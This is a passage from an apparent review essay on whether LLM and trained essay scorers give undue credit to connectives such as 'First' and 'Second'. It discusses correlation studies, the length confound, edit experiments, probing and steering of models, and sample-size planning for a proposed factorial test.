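The separate trait scores for the newspaper letters are another reason to doubt that the correlation reflects attention to logical progression. If it did, it should be strongest for organization and weak for conventions (spelling, punctuation and grammar). But the count of all transition phrases correlated at 0.28 with organization and 0.27 with conventions, and at between 0.26 and 0.30 with ideas, word choice and sentence fluency. The link between transition phrases and these scores therefore has little to do with organization in particular.

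GPT-3.5's low figures need a different explanation. On a scale from 1 to 6, it gave the letters an average of 1.90, while the human raters gave them about 4.3. Its scores correlated at only 0.23 with the first rater's, compared with 0.72 between the two raters. Scores so loosely related to essay quality will correlate weakly with almost any feature of the essays. The prompt was part of the problem, since adding two graded examples to it raised GPT-3.5's correlation with the first rater from 0.36 to 0.65 on a sample of 100 letters. Kundu and Barbosa did not report the correlation with transition phrases under the better prompt.

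### Longer essays contain more connectives

In the same data, students who made more spelling mistakes got slightly higher scores from the human raters, with correlations of 0.14 and 0.16 for the two raters of the letters. Kundu and Barbosa suggest that graders overlook such mistakes, which would explain a correlation of zero but not a positive one. A simpler explanation is that longer essays have room for more mistakes, and the raters gave longer essays higher scores. The number of words in a letter correlated with the two raters' scores at 0.74 and 0.75, much more strongly than any count of connectives.

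The same explanation could apply to transition phrases. If every student used one for every fifty words and raters scored essays only on length, a 200-word essay would have four transition phrases and a low score, and a 400-word essay would have eight and a higher score. The number of transition phrases would then correlate with scores exactly as strongly as length does, even though the raters ignored the phrases.

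Statisticians call length a confounder here, because it is related to both of the quantities being compared. A partial correlation removes its influence, in effect by asking whether essays of the same length get higher scores when they have more transition phrases:

$$r_{ts\cdot l} = \frac{r_{ts} - r_{tl}\,r_{sl}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{tl}^2)(1-r_{sl}^2)}}$$

Here $r_{ts}$ is the correlation between transition phrases and scores, $r_{sl}$ the correlation between scores and length, and $r_{tl}$ the correlation between transition phrases and length. For the first rater of the letters, $r_{ts}$ is 0.34 and $r_{sl}$ is 0.74. Kundu and Barbosa do not give $r_{tl}$, so the 0.40 used here is an assumption. With it, the top of the fraction is 0.34 − 0.40 × 0.74 = 0.044, the bottom is 0.616, and the partial correlation is about 0.07. A correlation of 0.34 corresponds to 12% of the variation in scores, while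 one of 0.07 corresponds to half a percent.

The correlation between transition phrases and length depends only on the essays, so the same assumed value applies to every grader of the letters. The table includes Llama 3, which Kundu and Barbosa added late in their study.

| Grader of the letters | Transition phrases and score | Length and score | Transition phrases and score with length held constant (assuming 0.40) |
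|---|---|---|---|
| Human rater 1 | 0.34 | 0.74 | 0.07 |
| Human rater 2 | 0.37 | 0.75 | 0.12 |
| Llama 2 | 0.32 | 0.66 | 0.08 |
| Llama 3 | 0.20 | 0.53 | −0.02 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.05 | 0.20 | −0.03 |

Most of the apparent difference between the graders is gone. Llama 2 falls between the two human raters, and all five figures are small.

The result depends on the assumed correlation of 0.40 between the number of transition phrases and length, but that value is not extreme. The letters averaged 410 words, with a standard deviation of 136. If all students used transition phrases at the same rate and the phrases fell at random, their number would correlate with length at about 0.42 if letters averaged two phrases each and about 0.60 if they averaged five. Real students differ in their habits, which would lower these figures. If the assumed correlation were 0.30, the first rater's partial correlation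 would be 0.18. The partial correlation would be zero at an assumed value of 0.46 and negative above that.

A second check needs no assumed value. If graders responded only to length, dividing each grader's correlation with transition phrases by that grader's correlation with length would give the same fraction for every grader. The fractions are 0.46 and 0.49 for the human raters of the letters and 0.48 for Llama 2. We would expect this similarity if they had all ignored connectives, though it doesn't prove that they did. The fraction is lower for Llama 3 (0.38) and GPT-3.5 (0.25), but GPT-3.5's correlations are so small that its fraction means little.

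In the patience essays, the human raters may have given transition phrases some weight apart from essay length. If we again assume a correlation of 0.40 between transition phrases and length, the human raters' partial correlations are 0.16 and 0.17, compared with 0.11 for Llama 3 and 0.07 for Llama 2. But these essays varied more in length relative to their average, so the correlation between transition phrases and length was probably higher. If it was 0.50, the human figures drop to 0.07 and 0.08.

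Holding length constant can also overcorrect. A student with four reasons writes more than a student with one, and has more use for "second" and "finally". Some of the credit the formula assigns to length may be credit for having more to say, which legitimately earns a higher score. Counting connectives per hundred words would avoid the crudest part of the problem, but the rate would still depend on how many reasons there were to connect.

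Kundu and Barbosa argue that essay length itself probably has no bearing on the score, and that better students write more in the time allowed. The same reasoning applies to transition phrases. If better students also use more of them, a grader who rewards those students for their ideas will seem to reward their connectives.

In the 50 ELLIPSE essays that Yoon and colleagues used, word count was only weakly related to the human scores. Length would therefore distort a count of connectives much less there than in the newspaper letters.

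### Newer models, and what researchers measured in them

In *LLMs Do Not Grade Essays Like Humans*, Mathew, Taher and colleagues (2026), including Kundu and Barbosa, repeated the exercise with newer models such as GPT-4.1, GPT-5 mini and Llama 4 Scout. They used the same two sets of ASAP essays and added 1,917 essays by undergraduates learning English, from the DREsS collection. With the standard prompt, no model had a QWK above 0.30 with the human raters on the ASAP essays, compared with 0.72 between the two raters. GPT-5 mini had a QWK of 0.14 on the letters and 0.16 on the patience essays. Newer models did not consistently agree better with people than older ones did.

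These results are poor by the field's standards. Li and colleagues found that agreement between models and human raters was generally moderate to good across the studies they reviewed. In *Comparing English Essay Scoring*, a 2026 conference paper on 1,244 essays by non-native speakers, GPT-4o's scores correlated with human scores at 0.58. Agreement on ASAP was low partly because the models used the scale differently from the human raters. GPT-5 mini's scores for the letters correlated with the raters' at 0.34 and 0.32, well above its QWK, which penalizes such differences.

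Mathew and colleagues looked at the essays' length, readability and language errors, but did not count connectives. Their main finding was that models gave higher scores than people did to short, undeveloped essays, and lower scores to long, well-developed ones with minor mistakes.

If length affects newer models' scores less than it affects human raters' scores, then any count that grows with length, such as the number of connectives, will correlate less with the models' scores. A repeat of the 2024 comparison might then seem to show that connectives affect GPT-5 mini's scores less than human scores, when the real difference is in the effect of length.

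But the finding about short and long essays doesn't establish even this much, because Mathew and colleagues also found that the models avoided the ends of the scale. If a model ranks essays exactly as the human raters do but compresses their scores of 1 to 6 into a range from 2 to 4, it will score the weakest essays too high and the strongest too low. Since the weakest ASAP essays are mostly short and the strongest mostly long, the model will seem to undervalue length even though its ranking matches the raters'.

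The researchers did search the models' feedback on the letters for terms such as "transitional phrases" and "linking word", and used a second language model to classify each mention as praise or criticism. Praise in the feedback went mainly to organization and content, while criticism covered a wider range of traits. Essays with higher scores generally got more praise. Mathew and colleagues take this as a sign that the models grade coherently, but their prompt asked for the score first, so the comments may just have been written to fit it. They also did not check the comments against the transitions in the essays, which they would need to do to find undeserved praise.

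There is better evidence that models give excess weight to language errors than to connectives. *Divergent Preferences Between Human Raters and Large Language Models*, another 2026 conference paper, compared the model Qwen with human raters on 505 English essays by Chinese high school students, estimating how much weight each gave to 16 features of the text. Overall scores were highly consistent, but Qwen gave more weight to accurate grammar, sophisticated vocabulary and complex syntax, especially in high-scoring essays. The human raters tolerated minor errors and cared more about content and visual presentation. The paper's summary does not mention connectives. The older ASAP figures show a similar pattern, with GPT-3.5's scores for the letters falling slightly as spelling mistakes increased, while the human scores rose slightly.

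Qwen and the human raters could value different things and still agree so closely overall, because students who write good English often also have more to say. Such graders disagree only on unusual essays, such as a strong argument in broken English.

### Inflated scores for coherence

If models scored connectives as coherence, they might give generous marks for coherence. *Assessing the Reliability and Validity of Large Language Models for Automated Assessment* (Gaggioli, Casaburi and colleagues, 2025) reports such marks from an Italian master's course in psychology. Each of the 67 students wrote a proposal of 2,500 to 3,000 words for a project to promote mental well-being. Two lecturers and five models, among them GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored the proposals for relevance, coherence, originality and feasibility.

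The human average for coherence was 8.31 out of 10. All five models scored it higher on average, by between 0.24 points (Mistral) and 1.58 points (Gemini). Coherence was worth more points than the other criteria, which explains some of the surplus, but every model's surplus was still largest for coherence as a share of the points available. Claude's was 13% for coherence and 11% for feasibility, its next largest.

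The models' coherence scores also did not predict which proposals the lecturers found more coherent. Rank correlations between each model's scores and the lecturers' ranged from −0.12 to 0.01. Gemini gave nearly every proposal full marks, averaging 9.90, so its scores barely distinguished between them.

Gaggioli and colleagues suggest that a model can judge coherence partly from structural markers, whereas judging relevance and feasibility requires knowledge of the subject and the course. If so, long proposals with headings and orderly paragraphs would look coherent to a model regardless of their reasoning, which would resemble over-rewarding connectives. However, the researchers did not measure connectives or any other markers, and the rubric given to the models required only a coherent and logical structure. The inflation could equally come from a general tendency not to criticize competent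 graduate work.

The human scores are also a weak standard in this case. They clustered near the top of the scale, and nobody had recorded which lecturer scored which proposal, so Gaggioli and colleagues could not measure how well the two lecturers agreed. A correlation near zero may therefore reflect noise in the lecturers' scores as well as the models' errors.

### Sixty-one features and a trained scorer

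Hemenway and Wolfe (2026), in *Feature-Based Explainability of Transformer Scoring Models*, measured connectives, but not in a prompted model. They trained versions of DeBERTa, a neural network in the same family as BERT, on about 12,700 human-scored responses to each of three writing tasks from grades 6 and 8. For each task, they trained one version to score expression and another to score conventions. The models' scores agreed closely with the human scores, with a QWK between 0.78 and 0.89.

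Hemenway and Wolfe then described each response using 61 features computed from its text. These included transition expressions, causal connectives and temporal connectives, along with measures of vocabulary, sentence structure and punctuation. They trained a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, to predict DeBERTa's scores from these features. On responses it had not seen, the forest accounted for 81% to 95% of the variation in those scores. The researchers could then estimate how much each feature contributed to the forest's predictions.

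The same feature, which Hemenway and Wolfe call cohesion strength, came first in all six cases. It combines the number of sentences in the response with the word overlap between neighbouring sentences, and it does not count connectives. Overlap is the number of words two sentences share divided by the number of different words in the two combined. In "The road was icy. The bus was late", the sentences share "the" and "was" out of six different words, so the overlap is a third. These shared words raise the measure, although they do nothing to link the icy road to the late bus. The other features that recurred near the top also measured word overlap or the number of sentences.

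This suggests that a scorer trained on human marks relies more on signs of length and repetition than on connectives. Connectives could matter more than their rank implies, however, because the features in the list overlap heavily, and when several carry the same information, a random forest may rank one high and the rest low. A feature that predicts DeBERTa's scores also need not be one that DeBERTa uses. For example, a score for conventions should depend on errors in grammar and punctuation, but the leading features were again cohesion strength and the number of sentences, while the measures of grammar and punctuation were much less prominent. Hemenway and Wolfe note that their measures of errors were simple, so the network may have responded to mistakes that their program did not count.

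Since DeBERTa learned from human scores and reproduced them well, the leading features probably correlate with the human scores too, as Sunny and colleagues' simple counts did. A program that did little more than count sentences could therefore come surprisingly close to the raters' marks, though this does not show that raters count sentences.

### Whether human scores can be the standard

Comparing models with human graders assumes that the graders give connectives the right weight. For the ASAP letters, that weight is above zero, because the rubric mentions transitions. An essay scored 3 may have "few transitions", a 4 "some transitional language", and a 5 transitional language throughout. At 6, the transitional language should be sophisticated. A rater who gave some credit for connectives was therefore following the rubric, and a model that ignored connectives would be misapplying it.

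But the rubric can't fully explain the raters' behaviour. The rubric for the patience essays mentions clear and logical connections between ideas or events, but not transitions. Yet the number of different transition phrases correlated more strongly with human scores for these essays, at 0.43 and 0.45, than for the letters, at 0.35 and 0.39. Stories may need more of these phrases because a reader has to know what happened next.

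Expert readers of more advanced writing seem to treat connectives differently. Crossley and McNamara asked experts to rate essays for overall quality and for individual features, including coherence. The coherence ratings were closely related to the overall ratings, but essays with more cohesive ties were not rated more coherent. If anything, the experts found essays more coherent when such cues were absent. Crossley and McNamara measured the ties with Coh-Metrix, a program that reports connectives per thousand words, so longer essays did not automatically have higher values.

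These findings conflict less with the ASAP correlations than they seem to. The ASAP correlations use the total number of transition phrases in children's essays, so essay length may explain most of the relation. Crossley and McNamara's experts read essays by older students, who presumably have less need to announce a second reason. A good writer can show the structure through the order of the ideas, and an expert reader can follow it. When an eighth-grader writes "second", it may be a sign that the student planned the letter at all. No single weight for connectives would suit both groups, so a model that matched the ASAP raters could still over-reward connectives by the standards of Crossley and McNamara's experts.

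Human scores also depend on the readers and on how a rubric divides the points. In Park and Han (2026), *When LLM Essays Outscore Student Essays*, three students of Korean language and literature scored 30 Korean essays on 16 criteria. Essays by language models beat those by school students by 18 points out of 100, and two formal criteria, correct spelling and suitable register, accounted for 44.7% of the difference. The readers agreed well on the total, with a reliability of 0.82 for their averaged scores, where 1 is perfect, but reliability was only 0.23 for natural phrasing. Park and Han conclude that human ratings are "not an unqualified ground truth". The sample was tiny, and the readers were also guessing which essays a machine had written while they scored them. Still, the study shows that readers can agree on a total while disagreeing about some of the qualities that go into it.

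A model and a human rater can give the same score for different reasons. In *Comparison of Scoring Rationales Between Large Language Models and Human Raters*, Hua, Jiao and Song (2025) compared the reasons that seven models and one experienced rater gave for their scores on 30 emails by students of Chinese. On a scale where 1 means identical, the average similarity between Claude 3.5 Sonnet's explanations and the rater's was 0.57 when their scores were equal and 0.62 when the scores differed by a point. The other models for which they describe both cases showed the same slight rise or hardly any change. With so few emails, the rise may be due to chance, but there is no sign that the explanations were more alike when the scores matched.

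A fairer test of whether a model over-rewards connectives would compare essays that human graders had scored equally. If the model gave higher scores to those with more connectives per hundred words, it would seem to give connectives more weight than the graders do. None of the studies above made this comparison.

Even this test could wrongly suggest that a model over-rewards connectives, because human scores are imprecise. Suppose that a perfect grader's scores always equal the true quality of the essay, and that better essays tend to have more connectives, with a correlation of 0.30 (an invented figure). Suppose also that the test compares the grader with a single human rater who is as reliable as the ASAP raters, whose scores correlated at 0.72 with each other. Among essays that the rater scored the same, the better ones will on average contain more connectives, and the perfect grader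 will score them higher. When the human score is held constant, the grader's scores will correlate with connectives at about 0.16, although connectives had no effect on them.

Averaging several raters' scores would shrink this false signal but not remove it. An experiment that changes only the connectives in an essay avoids it, because it compares the model's scores for the original and edited versions. Human readers are still needed, but only to judge whether the edit made the essay better or worse.

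## What happens to the score when an essay is edited

Researchers compare two versions of one essay by making a counterfactual edit, which changes one feature and leaves the rest as it was. Yoon and colleagues made such edits to four essays in 2023. Later experiments used hundreds or thousands of essays.

For a set of $n$ essays, the effect of an edit is the average change in the model's score:

$$\text{effect} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(S_i^{\text{edited}} - S_i^{\text{original}}\right)$$

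If three essays go from 3, 2 and 4 to 3.5, 2 and 4, the effect is 0.5/3, or 0.17 points.

The formula gives the effect of connectives only if nothing else that could move the score changed along with them. The model, its settings and the prompt have to stay the same. *Prompt Sensitivity in LLM-Based Essay Scoring is Model-Specific* compared GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash under systematically varied prompts and found that the wording of the instructions affects the models differently, so a change of prompt that was harmless with one model may not be harmless with another.

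It is hard to change an essay's connectives without changing anything else. Adding "First" makes the essay one word longer, and removing "because" usually means splitting a sentence. A model may also give the same essay a 3 on one occasion and a 3.5 on another. A careful experiment therefore includes a neutral edit for comparison, such as replacing a few words with synonyms.

### Eight edits to learners' essays

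In *Beyond Agreement*, Wang, Hu and Zhao (2024) applied eight edits to essays from TOEFL11 and ELLIPSE. Two damaged the organization by shuffling sentences, either within each paragraph or across the whole essay. Three introduced errors in spelling, subject-verb agreement or word order. For the other three, GPT-4 Turbo rewrote the essay to correct its errors, make the language fancier or make it simpler.

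Three of the scorers, BERT and two related networks, were trained on thousands of human-scored essays. The others were GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and two sizes of Llama 3, all long since superseded, which were prompted with a rubric and the essay. Neither rubric mentioned transitional words. The table gives the average effects on the scores of the 1,100 TOEFL11 test essays, on a scale from 1 to 5, when the prompts included no sample essays.

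| Edit | BERT | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors corrected | +1.03 | +0.64 | +0.92 | +0.64 |
| Words misspelled | −0.92 | −0.76 | −0.80 | −0.56 |
| Verb agreement broken | −0.22 | −0.20 | −0.35 | −0.24 |
| Word order broken | −1.26 | −0.59 | −0.80 | −0.41 |
| Language made fancier | +0.42 | +0.27 | +0.66 | +1.19 |
| Language made simpler | −0.69 | +0.01 | −0.24 | −0.17 |
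| Sentences shuffled within paragraphs | −0.01 | −0.31 | −0.24 | −0.15 |
| Sentences shuffled across the essay | −0.01 | −0.42 | −0.29 | −0.19 |

BERT's scores changed a lot in response to errors but hardly at all when the sentences were reordered. Yet BERT agreed with the human scores much better than the prompted models did, with a QWK of 0.74 against 0.38 for GPT-4. So a scorer can match human marks well on ordinary essays without taking into account whether one sentence follows from another. Scorers that barely react to damage were already known from *Evaluation Toolkit For Robustness Testing Of Automatic Essay Scoring Systems* (2020), in which two of five older systems changed their scores only a little when the researchers added text to the responses.

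The prompted models gave shuffled essays only slightly lower scores. GPT-4 took off less when all of an essay's sentences were shuffled (0.29) than when half of them had faulty verb agreement (0.35). Shuffling sentences within their paragraphs lowered the score by 0.24, and moving them between paragraphs as well lowered it by only 0.05 more. If GPT-4's scores reflected how the argument develops from introduction to conclusion, one would expect a bigger difference.

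Shuffling the whole text lowered scores even less on the ELLIPSE essays, by 0.18 for GPT-3.5 and about 0.2 for GPT-4. Part of the reason may be that the prompted models graded strictly, so scores that were already low could not fall much further. Shuffling also does less damage to an essay that was disorganized to begin with.

Wang and colleagues also trained GPT-3.5 further on ELLIPSE essays with human scores. This raised its agreement with the human scores to about BERT's level, and they conclude that the model stayed sensitive to all the qualities they had edited. The results for organization are less consistent. Shuffling within paragraphs lowered scores by 0.18 points after training on 100 essays and by 0.14 after training on 800, but raised them by 0.06 after training on 200, a difference small enough to be chance.

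### Fancier wording

Llama 3 70B added 1.19 points for fancier language on TOEFL11 and 1.63 on ELLIPSE, several times what it took off for destroying the order of the sentences. It is hard to say whether the gain was deserved, because no human scored the edited essays. The TOEFL rubric includes varied sentences and good word choice among its criteria. But in the example that Wang and colleagues print, the edit changes a student's plan to open a shoe shop into a plan to "inaugurate my own boutique", and a human grader might not have given that a higher score.

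Fewer mistakes probably don't explain the gain in score. GPT-4 Turbo made the fancier versions from essays it had already corrected. The fancier versions seem to have been compared with those corrected essays, since the reported density of errors hardly differs between the two.

However, the rewrite in the printed example also merged three paragraphs into one and turned "I'm also going to learn how to invest my money" into a sentence that opens with the connective "Concurrently". Such words may account for some unknown part of the extra points. The researchers checked vocabulary, sentence length and errors before and after each rewrite, but they did not count connectives.

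### Shuffling in the feedback

GPT-4's comments reflected the shuffling even less than its scores did. Wang and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo write feedback on 200 pairs of ELLIPSE essays, 25 for each kind of edit. Three graduate students in linguistics read each pair's feedback without seeing the essays and judged, by majority vote, which feedback was for the edited version.

The students were right every time for fancier language, in 80% of cases for broken word order, in 40% for sentences shuffled within paragraphs, and in only 20% (5 of 25 pairs) for sentences shuffled across the essay. In the other 20 of those pairs, they picked the wrong one twice and could not decide 18 times.

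The researchers suggest that many of these essays were loosely organized to begin with, so GPT-4 recommended better transitions and a clearer flow whether or not the sentences had been shuffled. Because this advice fit nearly every essay, it could not show which ones had been shuffled.

One printed pair shows the opposite problem. The edit only misspelled some words, but it also made GPT-4's remarks on organization harsher. GPT-4 found a clear topic sentence and abrupt transitions in the original essay, but in the misspelled version it called the transitions "abrupt or missing" and found no clear thesis statement.

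### Stray connectives in shuffled essays

Shuffling damages more than the order of ideas. Take the better of the two library passages with stock connectives, and shuffle it:

> Second, on weekdays the library closes at five, an hour after the school bus gets in. In conclusion, a Sunday opening would give them one full day at a desk. The town library should open on Sundays. First, many students share a bedroom and have no quiet place to study.

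A grader who follows the argument will mark this shuffled essay down, but so will one who ignores the argument and checks only that "First" comes before "Second" and that "In conclusion" comes at the end. The pronoun "them" also shows that the sentences have been moved, because it now appears before any mention of the students it refers to. When GPT-4 takes 0.29 points off a shuffled essay, the deduction may therefore reflect the disrupted argument or only a misplaced word such as "First".

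A score that does not fall is ambiguous too. Shuffling leaves every word in the essay, so a scorer that only counted connectives would give the shuffled version the same mark. We would expect BERT's loss of 0.01 from such a scorer, but also from one that ignored connectives.

Some essays also still mostly make sense after shuffling. A list of independent reasons makes about as much sense in one order as in another, and many school essays are lists of reasons. A small drop in score may be right for those essays.

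An experimenter could delete all the connectives, shuffle the sentences, and then insert "First", "Second" and "In conclusion" in their usual order, so that only the ideas were out of order. Wang and colleagues did not do this, so their results show that sentence order affects the scores prompted models give, but not whether the effect comes from misplaced connectives or disordered ideas.

### Probing and steering 25 small models

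Researchers can examine what happens inside a model as it processes an essay, as well as comparing the essay with its score. *Inside the Scorer* does this for 25 open-weight base models, which have been trained to predict text but not to follow instructions. The largest has 10.3 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. Each model processed the same 75 human-scored short answers, emails and essays from BESTEP, an English test for college students in Taiwan.

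A language model processes text in layers, and each layer represents every word or piece of a word as a long list of numbers, called activations. Probing tests what information the activations contain. The researchers gave a model the grading prompt and a response, and recorded the activations at the point where the model would write its score. They then fitted a regression to predict the human score from the activations, using all the responses but one, and tested it on the one left out. They repeated this for every response. At the best layer, the predictions accounted on average for 77% of the variation in human scores for the essays, 63% for the emails and 43% for the short answers.

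This shows that the activations contain information about quality, but not that the model uses it to produce its own score. The information was usually weaker in the last layer, just before the model outputs the score, where accuracy fell by about a third.

To study each trait separately, the researchers had Llama 3.3 70B weaken 26 good responses on one trait at a time, which made 104 altered versions. To lower cohesion, it removed connectives and split joined sentences. The researchers then subtracted the average activations for the weakened versions from the average for the originals. The result is called a direction because adding it to a model's activations should move them from values typical of poor cohesion towards values typical of good cohesion.

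The similarity between two directions is 1 if they are the same and 0 if they are unrelated. After a correction for noise, the cohesion direction had a similarity of 0.61 with the vocabulary direction, 0.39 with the grammar direction and only 0.08 with the direction for the relevance of the argument. The models therefore represented a lack of connectives in the essays quite differently from a weak argument.

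Steering tests whether such a direction affects the score. For cohesion it works like this:

1. Give the model a response without its connectives and note the score.
2. Give it the same response again, but add the cohesion direction to the activations at one layer.
3. Repeat this with the direction for another trait, such as grammar.
4. Compare how much the score rose each time.

The cohesion direction did not repair the score of this response much better than the grammar direction, as it would have if the model had a separate control for cohesion. Directions for five of the six traits raised scores, by averages of 0.17 to 0.36 points, but across all comparisons the matching direction raised them by only 0.007 points more than a mismatched one, or about 2% of its effect. This advantage stayed negligible when the researchers removed the part that two directions had in common, and when they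 looked separately at the seven models that agreed best with human graders.

This is a problem for anyone who asks such a model for a separate cohesion score. The model has some information about cohesion, but its score seems to depend on a general sense of better or worse. It may have learned this from people, whose overall impression of an essay is known to influence their marks for individual traits. The researchers could not check this because the 75 responses had no human trait scores.

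Of the six traits, only the relevance of the argument had a direction with no detectable effect on the score (an average of −0.08, with a confidence interval from −0.20 to 0.02). The evidence is too thin to conclude that the scorer over-rewards connectives, although a scorer that penalised missing connectives but not irrelevant arguments would produce this pattern. The relevance direction comes from only 12 pairs of essays, and the cohesion direction seems to act mostly as a general direction for higher scores.

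### The missing figure

*Inside the Scorer* reports how steering changed the scores of the responses weakened by removing connectives, but not how much lower those responses scored than the originals before any steering. That second number is much simpler and would have helped more with the question of connectives. The altered responses are available to other researchers on request, so someone could still make the comparison.

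Even then, the drop would not be due to the loss of stock connectives alone. In the example in *Inside the Scorer*, the edit to an email about a new food court removes "First of all" and "In this way", but it also removes a "because" and with it the stated reason for an opinion. The student had joined two points in one sentence, and the edit splits them into two sentences that both end with "might be appealing to more students". A grader could reasonably mark the edited email down for being repetitive and choppy, even if it gave no weight to "First of all".

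The models also poorly represent the ones that teachers use. Their scores had a median correlation of only 0.41 with human scores, and instruction-following models may behave differently.

### Edits tested on models of 2026

Walsh and Ivan (2026), in *Measuring What Matters—or What's Convenient?*, come closer to current practice. Their scoring system uses GPT-5-series models to find relevant features in a response, and a regression then turns those features into a score from 1 to 5. The responses come from a situational judgment test, in which students say how they would handle a difficult situation, such as two friends disagreeing about how to run a group project. The test is meant to measure skills such as collaboration, so good writing earns no points.

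Walsh and Ivan added different kinds of text to 545 responses and scored them again. Adding a sentence of the sort students memorize, "I would approach the situation in a respectful, non-confrontational, and non-judgmental manner," raised the average score from 3.11 to 3.28. Padding that restated the scenario made the responses 77% longer but had no effect on the score, and repeating the whole response lowered the average to 2.82.

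The last result differs from that of *Investigating Adversarial Robustness in LLM-based AES* (Ravindran and Choi, 2025), which found that duplicated text inflated the scores given by a DeBERTa network trained on scored essays. Walsh and Ivan put the gain at 0.93 points on a six-point scale. They also mention research on e-rater in which inserting phrases such as "on the other hand" and "in the final analysis" had an outsized effect. A trick that works on one kind of scorer can thus fail or backfire on another, and results for trained scorers are a poor guide to prompted ones.

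Like a stock connective, the memorized sentence fits almost any answer. But it also conveys that the student would be respectful, which may deserve a little credit on a test of people skills, while "in conclusion" conveys less. The gain of 0.17 points shows that a current system can slightly reward a memorized sentence, but not whether it would reward a stock phrase that adds no content.

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied incoherent text in *Coherence-Aware Distributional Evaluation of Open-Ended Text Generation*. They damaged 500 passages from websites, Wikipedia and Reddit in nine ways. As a control, they had a model paraphrase the same number of sentences without changing their meaning. The model Qwen3.5-27B then rated every version from 0 to 10 for logical consistency, flow and overall quality.

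One of the nine edits, called a broken transition, gives a sentence a fluent continuation unrelated to the text. In the paper's example, a remark that a man's suicide suddenly made more sense continues with "but the moon is made of green cheese". The word "but" joins two ideas that do not belong together, much as a connective does in the weaker library passage. With three such sentences per passage, the average rating shifted by 26 times the ordinary variation between samples of undamaged text. Shuffled sentences shifted it by 28 times that variation, and harmless paraphrases by 0.3 times.

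So a 2026 model of moderate size can tell incoherent passages from reworded ones, even when a connective joins the parts that don't fit together. This counts against the idea that a "but" or a "first" is enough to make nonsense look coherent to such a model. But the test was easy. Liu and colleagues told the model to look for logical consistency, and a mention of green cheese is easier to spot than two paragraphs that make the same point. They also didn't test the damaged passages without the "but", so their experiment could not have shown whether the connective slightly reduced the penalty.

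### Four versions of every essay

The library passages suggest a better experiment. Each essay would come in four versions: with linked or unlinked ideas, and with or without stock connectives. Call the average scores $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$:

| | Without stock connectives | With stock connectives |
|---|---|---|
| **Ideas linked** | $a$ | $b$ |
| **Ideas unlinked** | $c$ | $d$ |

Three quantities summarize the results:

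$$\text{effect of connectives} = \frac{(b-a)+(d-c)}{2}$$

$$\text{effect of coherence} = \frac{(a+b)-(c+d)}{2}$$

$$\text{interaction} = (b-a)-(d-c)$$

The first two are called main effects. The interaction is positive if connectives raise the score more in a coherent essay than in an incoherent one, and negative if they help the incoherent essay more.

The interaction matters because quite different graders can have the same main effect of connectives. The scores below are invented.

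| Imaginary grader | $a$ | $b$ | $c$ | $d$ | Connectives | Coherence | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credits connectives only where they fit | 4.0 | 4.1 | 2.0 | 1.9 | 0.0 | 2.1 | +0.2 |
| Adds the same bonus everywhere | 3.8 | 4.1 | 2.0 | 2.3 | 0.3 | 1.8 | 0.0 |
| Mistakes connectives for coherence | 4.0 | 4.0 | 2.0 | 2.6 | 0.3 | 1.7 | −0.6 |

The second and third grading models both give connectives 0.3 points on average. But the third gives nothing for them in a good essay and 0.6 points in a bad one, so a student with a bad essay has the most to gain from adding them.

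The two halves of Yoon and colleagues' complaint can be tested separately. Undeserved credit for connectives would show up in $d-c$, the gain from adding them to an essay whose ideas do not connect. Unfair treatment of smooth essays without connectives would show up as a $b-a$ larger than the small benefit that readers get from signposts. Human readers would also have to score the same versions, preferably with each reader seeing only one version of an essay so that nobody guesses the experiment's purpose.

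The versions with unlinked ideas are the hardest to write. They need different content from the linked versions, but the same length, vocabulary level and number of errors. Otherwise, the effects of differences in length, vocabulary or errors would be mistaken for an effect of coherence. Stripping, shuffling and renumbering the sentences requires no new content, but works only for essays in which the order matters. Using both methods would be safer than relying on one.

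The connectives also need a control, such as a version of the essay with neutral openers in the same places ("In our town" instead of "First"). If these openers raised the score as much as the connectives did, the model would be responding to the extra words or to the varied sentence openings.

Researchers could also use the same versions of the essays to count how often a model's comments include praise for connectives that link nothing. Yoon and colleagues did not count this.

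As of December 2026, no experiment of this kind appears to have been published on a model from 2025 or 2026. Walsh and Ivan added a formula but did not vary coherence, and Liu and colleagues varied coherence but not connectives.

### How many essays the test needs

Four essays are far too few to detect a small effect, even apart from the rounding of scores, because the same edit changes the scores of different essays by different amounts, and each essay strongly affects an average of four. The results of Wang and colleagues give a rough idea of the spread. For GPT-3.5 and whole-essay shuffling, their average change across 1,100 essays had a margin of 0.03 points either way. Assuming that this is the usual 95% interval, the changes for individual essays had a standard deviation of about half a point.

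With that spread, the margin of error would be about 0.8 points for four essays, 0.1 for 100 and 0.05 for 400. An 80% chance of detecting a 0.1-point bonus for connectives would take about 200 essays. Detecting an interaction of the same size would take twice as many, because it is a difference between two effects and has the noise of both. Adding a few connectives probably makes scores vary less than shuffling an essay does, so these figures may be somewhat too high. Walsh and Ivan used simulations to plan their own experiment and settled on at least 500 responses.

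A finer measure of the score would also help. *Inside the Scorer* averaged the possible scores, weighting each by the probability that the model gave it, instead of using the score that the model would print. Suppose a model gives a 60% chance to a 3 and a 40% chance to a 4, for an expected score of 3.4. If adding "First" and "Second" changes the chances to 55% and 45%, the expected score rises to 3.45, but a model that always prints its most likely score would still print a 3. Where a company does not disclose these probabilities, a researcher can have the model score each version many times, with some randomness in its choice of words, and average the results.

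## Whether reliance on connectives is a learned shortcut

An experiment could show that "First" and "Second" raise the scores of incoherent essays without showing why. The model may have learned to treat connectives as a sign of good writing, and so score essays by their connectives instead of by how well their ideas fit together. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, call this kind of rule a shortcut, meaning one that performs well on standard tests but fails under more challenging conditions.

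In their simplest example, they trained a small neural network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network classified new pictures with the same layout correctly, but it did no better than chance when the shapes appeared elsewhere. It had learned to use the shapes' location instead of their appearance. Testing it on more pictures with the original layout would never have revealed this, because either location or shape was enough to classify all of them correctly.

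Geirhos and colleagues sort decision rules by the kinds of data they work on. The table applies their scheme to an imaginary exam in which the more coherent essays also contain more connectives.

| Scoring rule | Training essays | New essays from the same exam | Essays where connectives and coherence disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give every essay a 3 | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Memorize the score of each training essay | Works | Fails | Fails |
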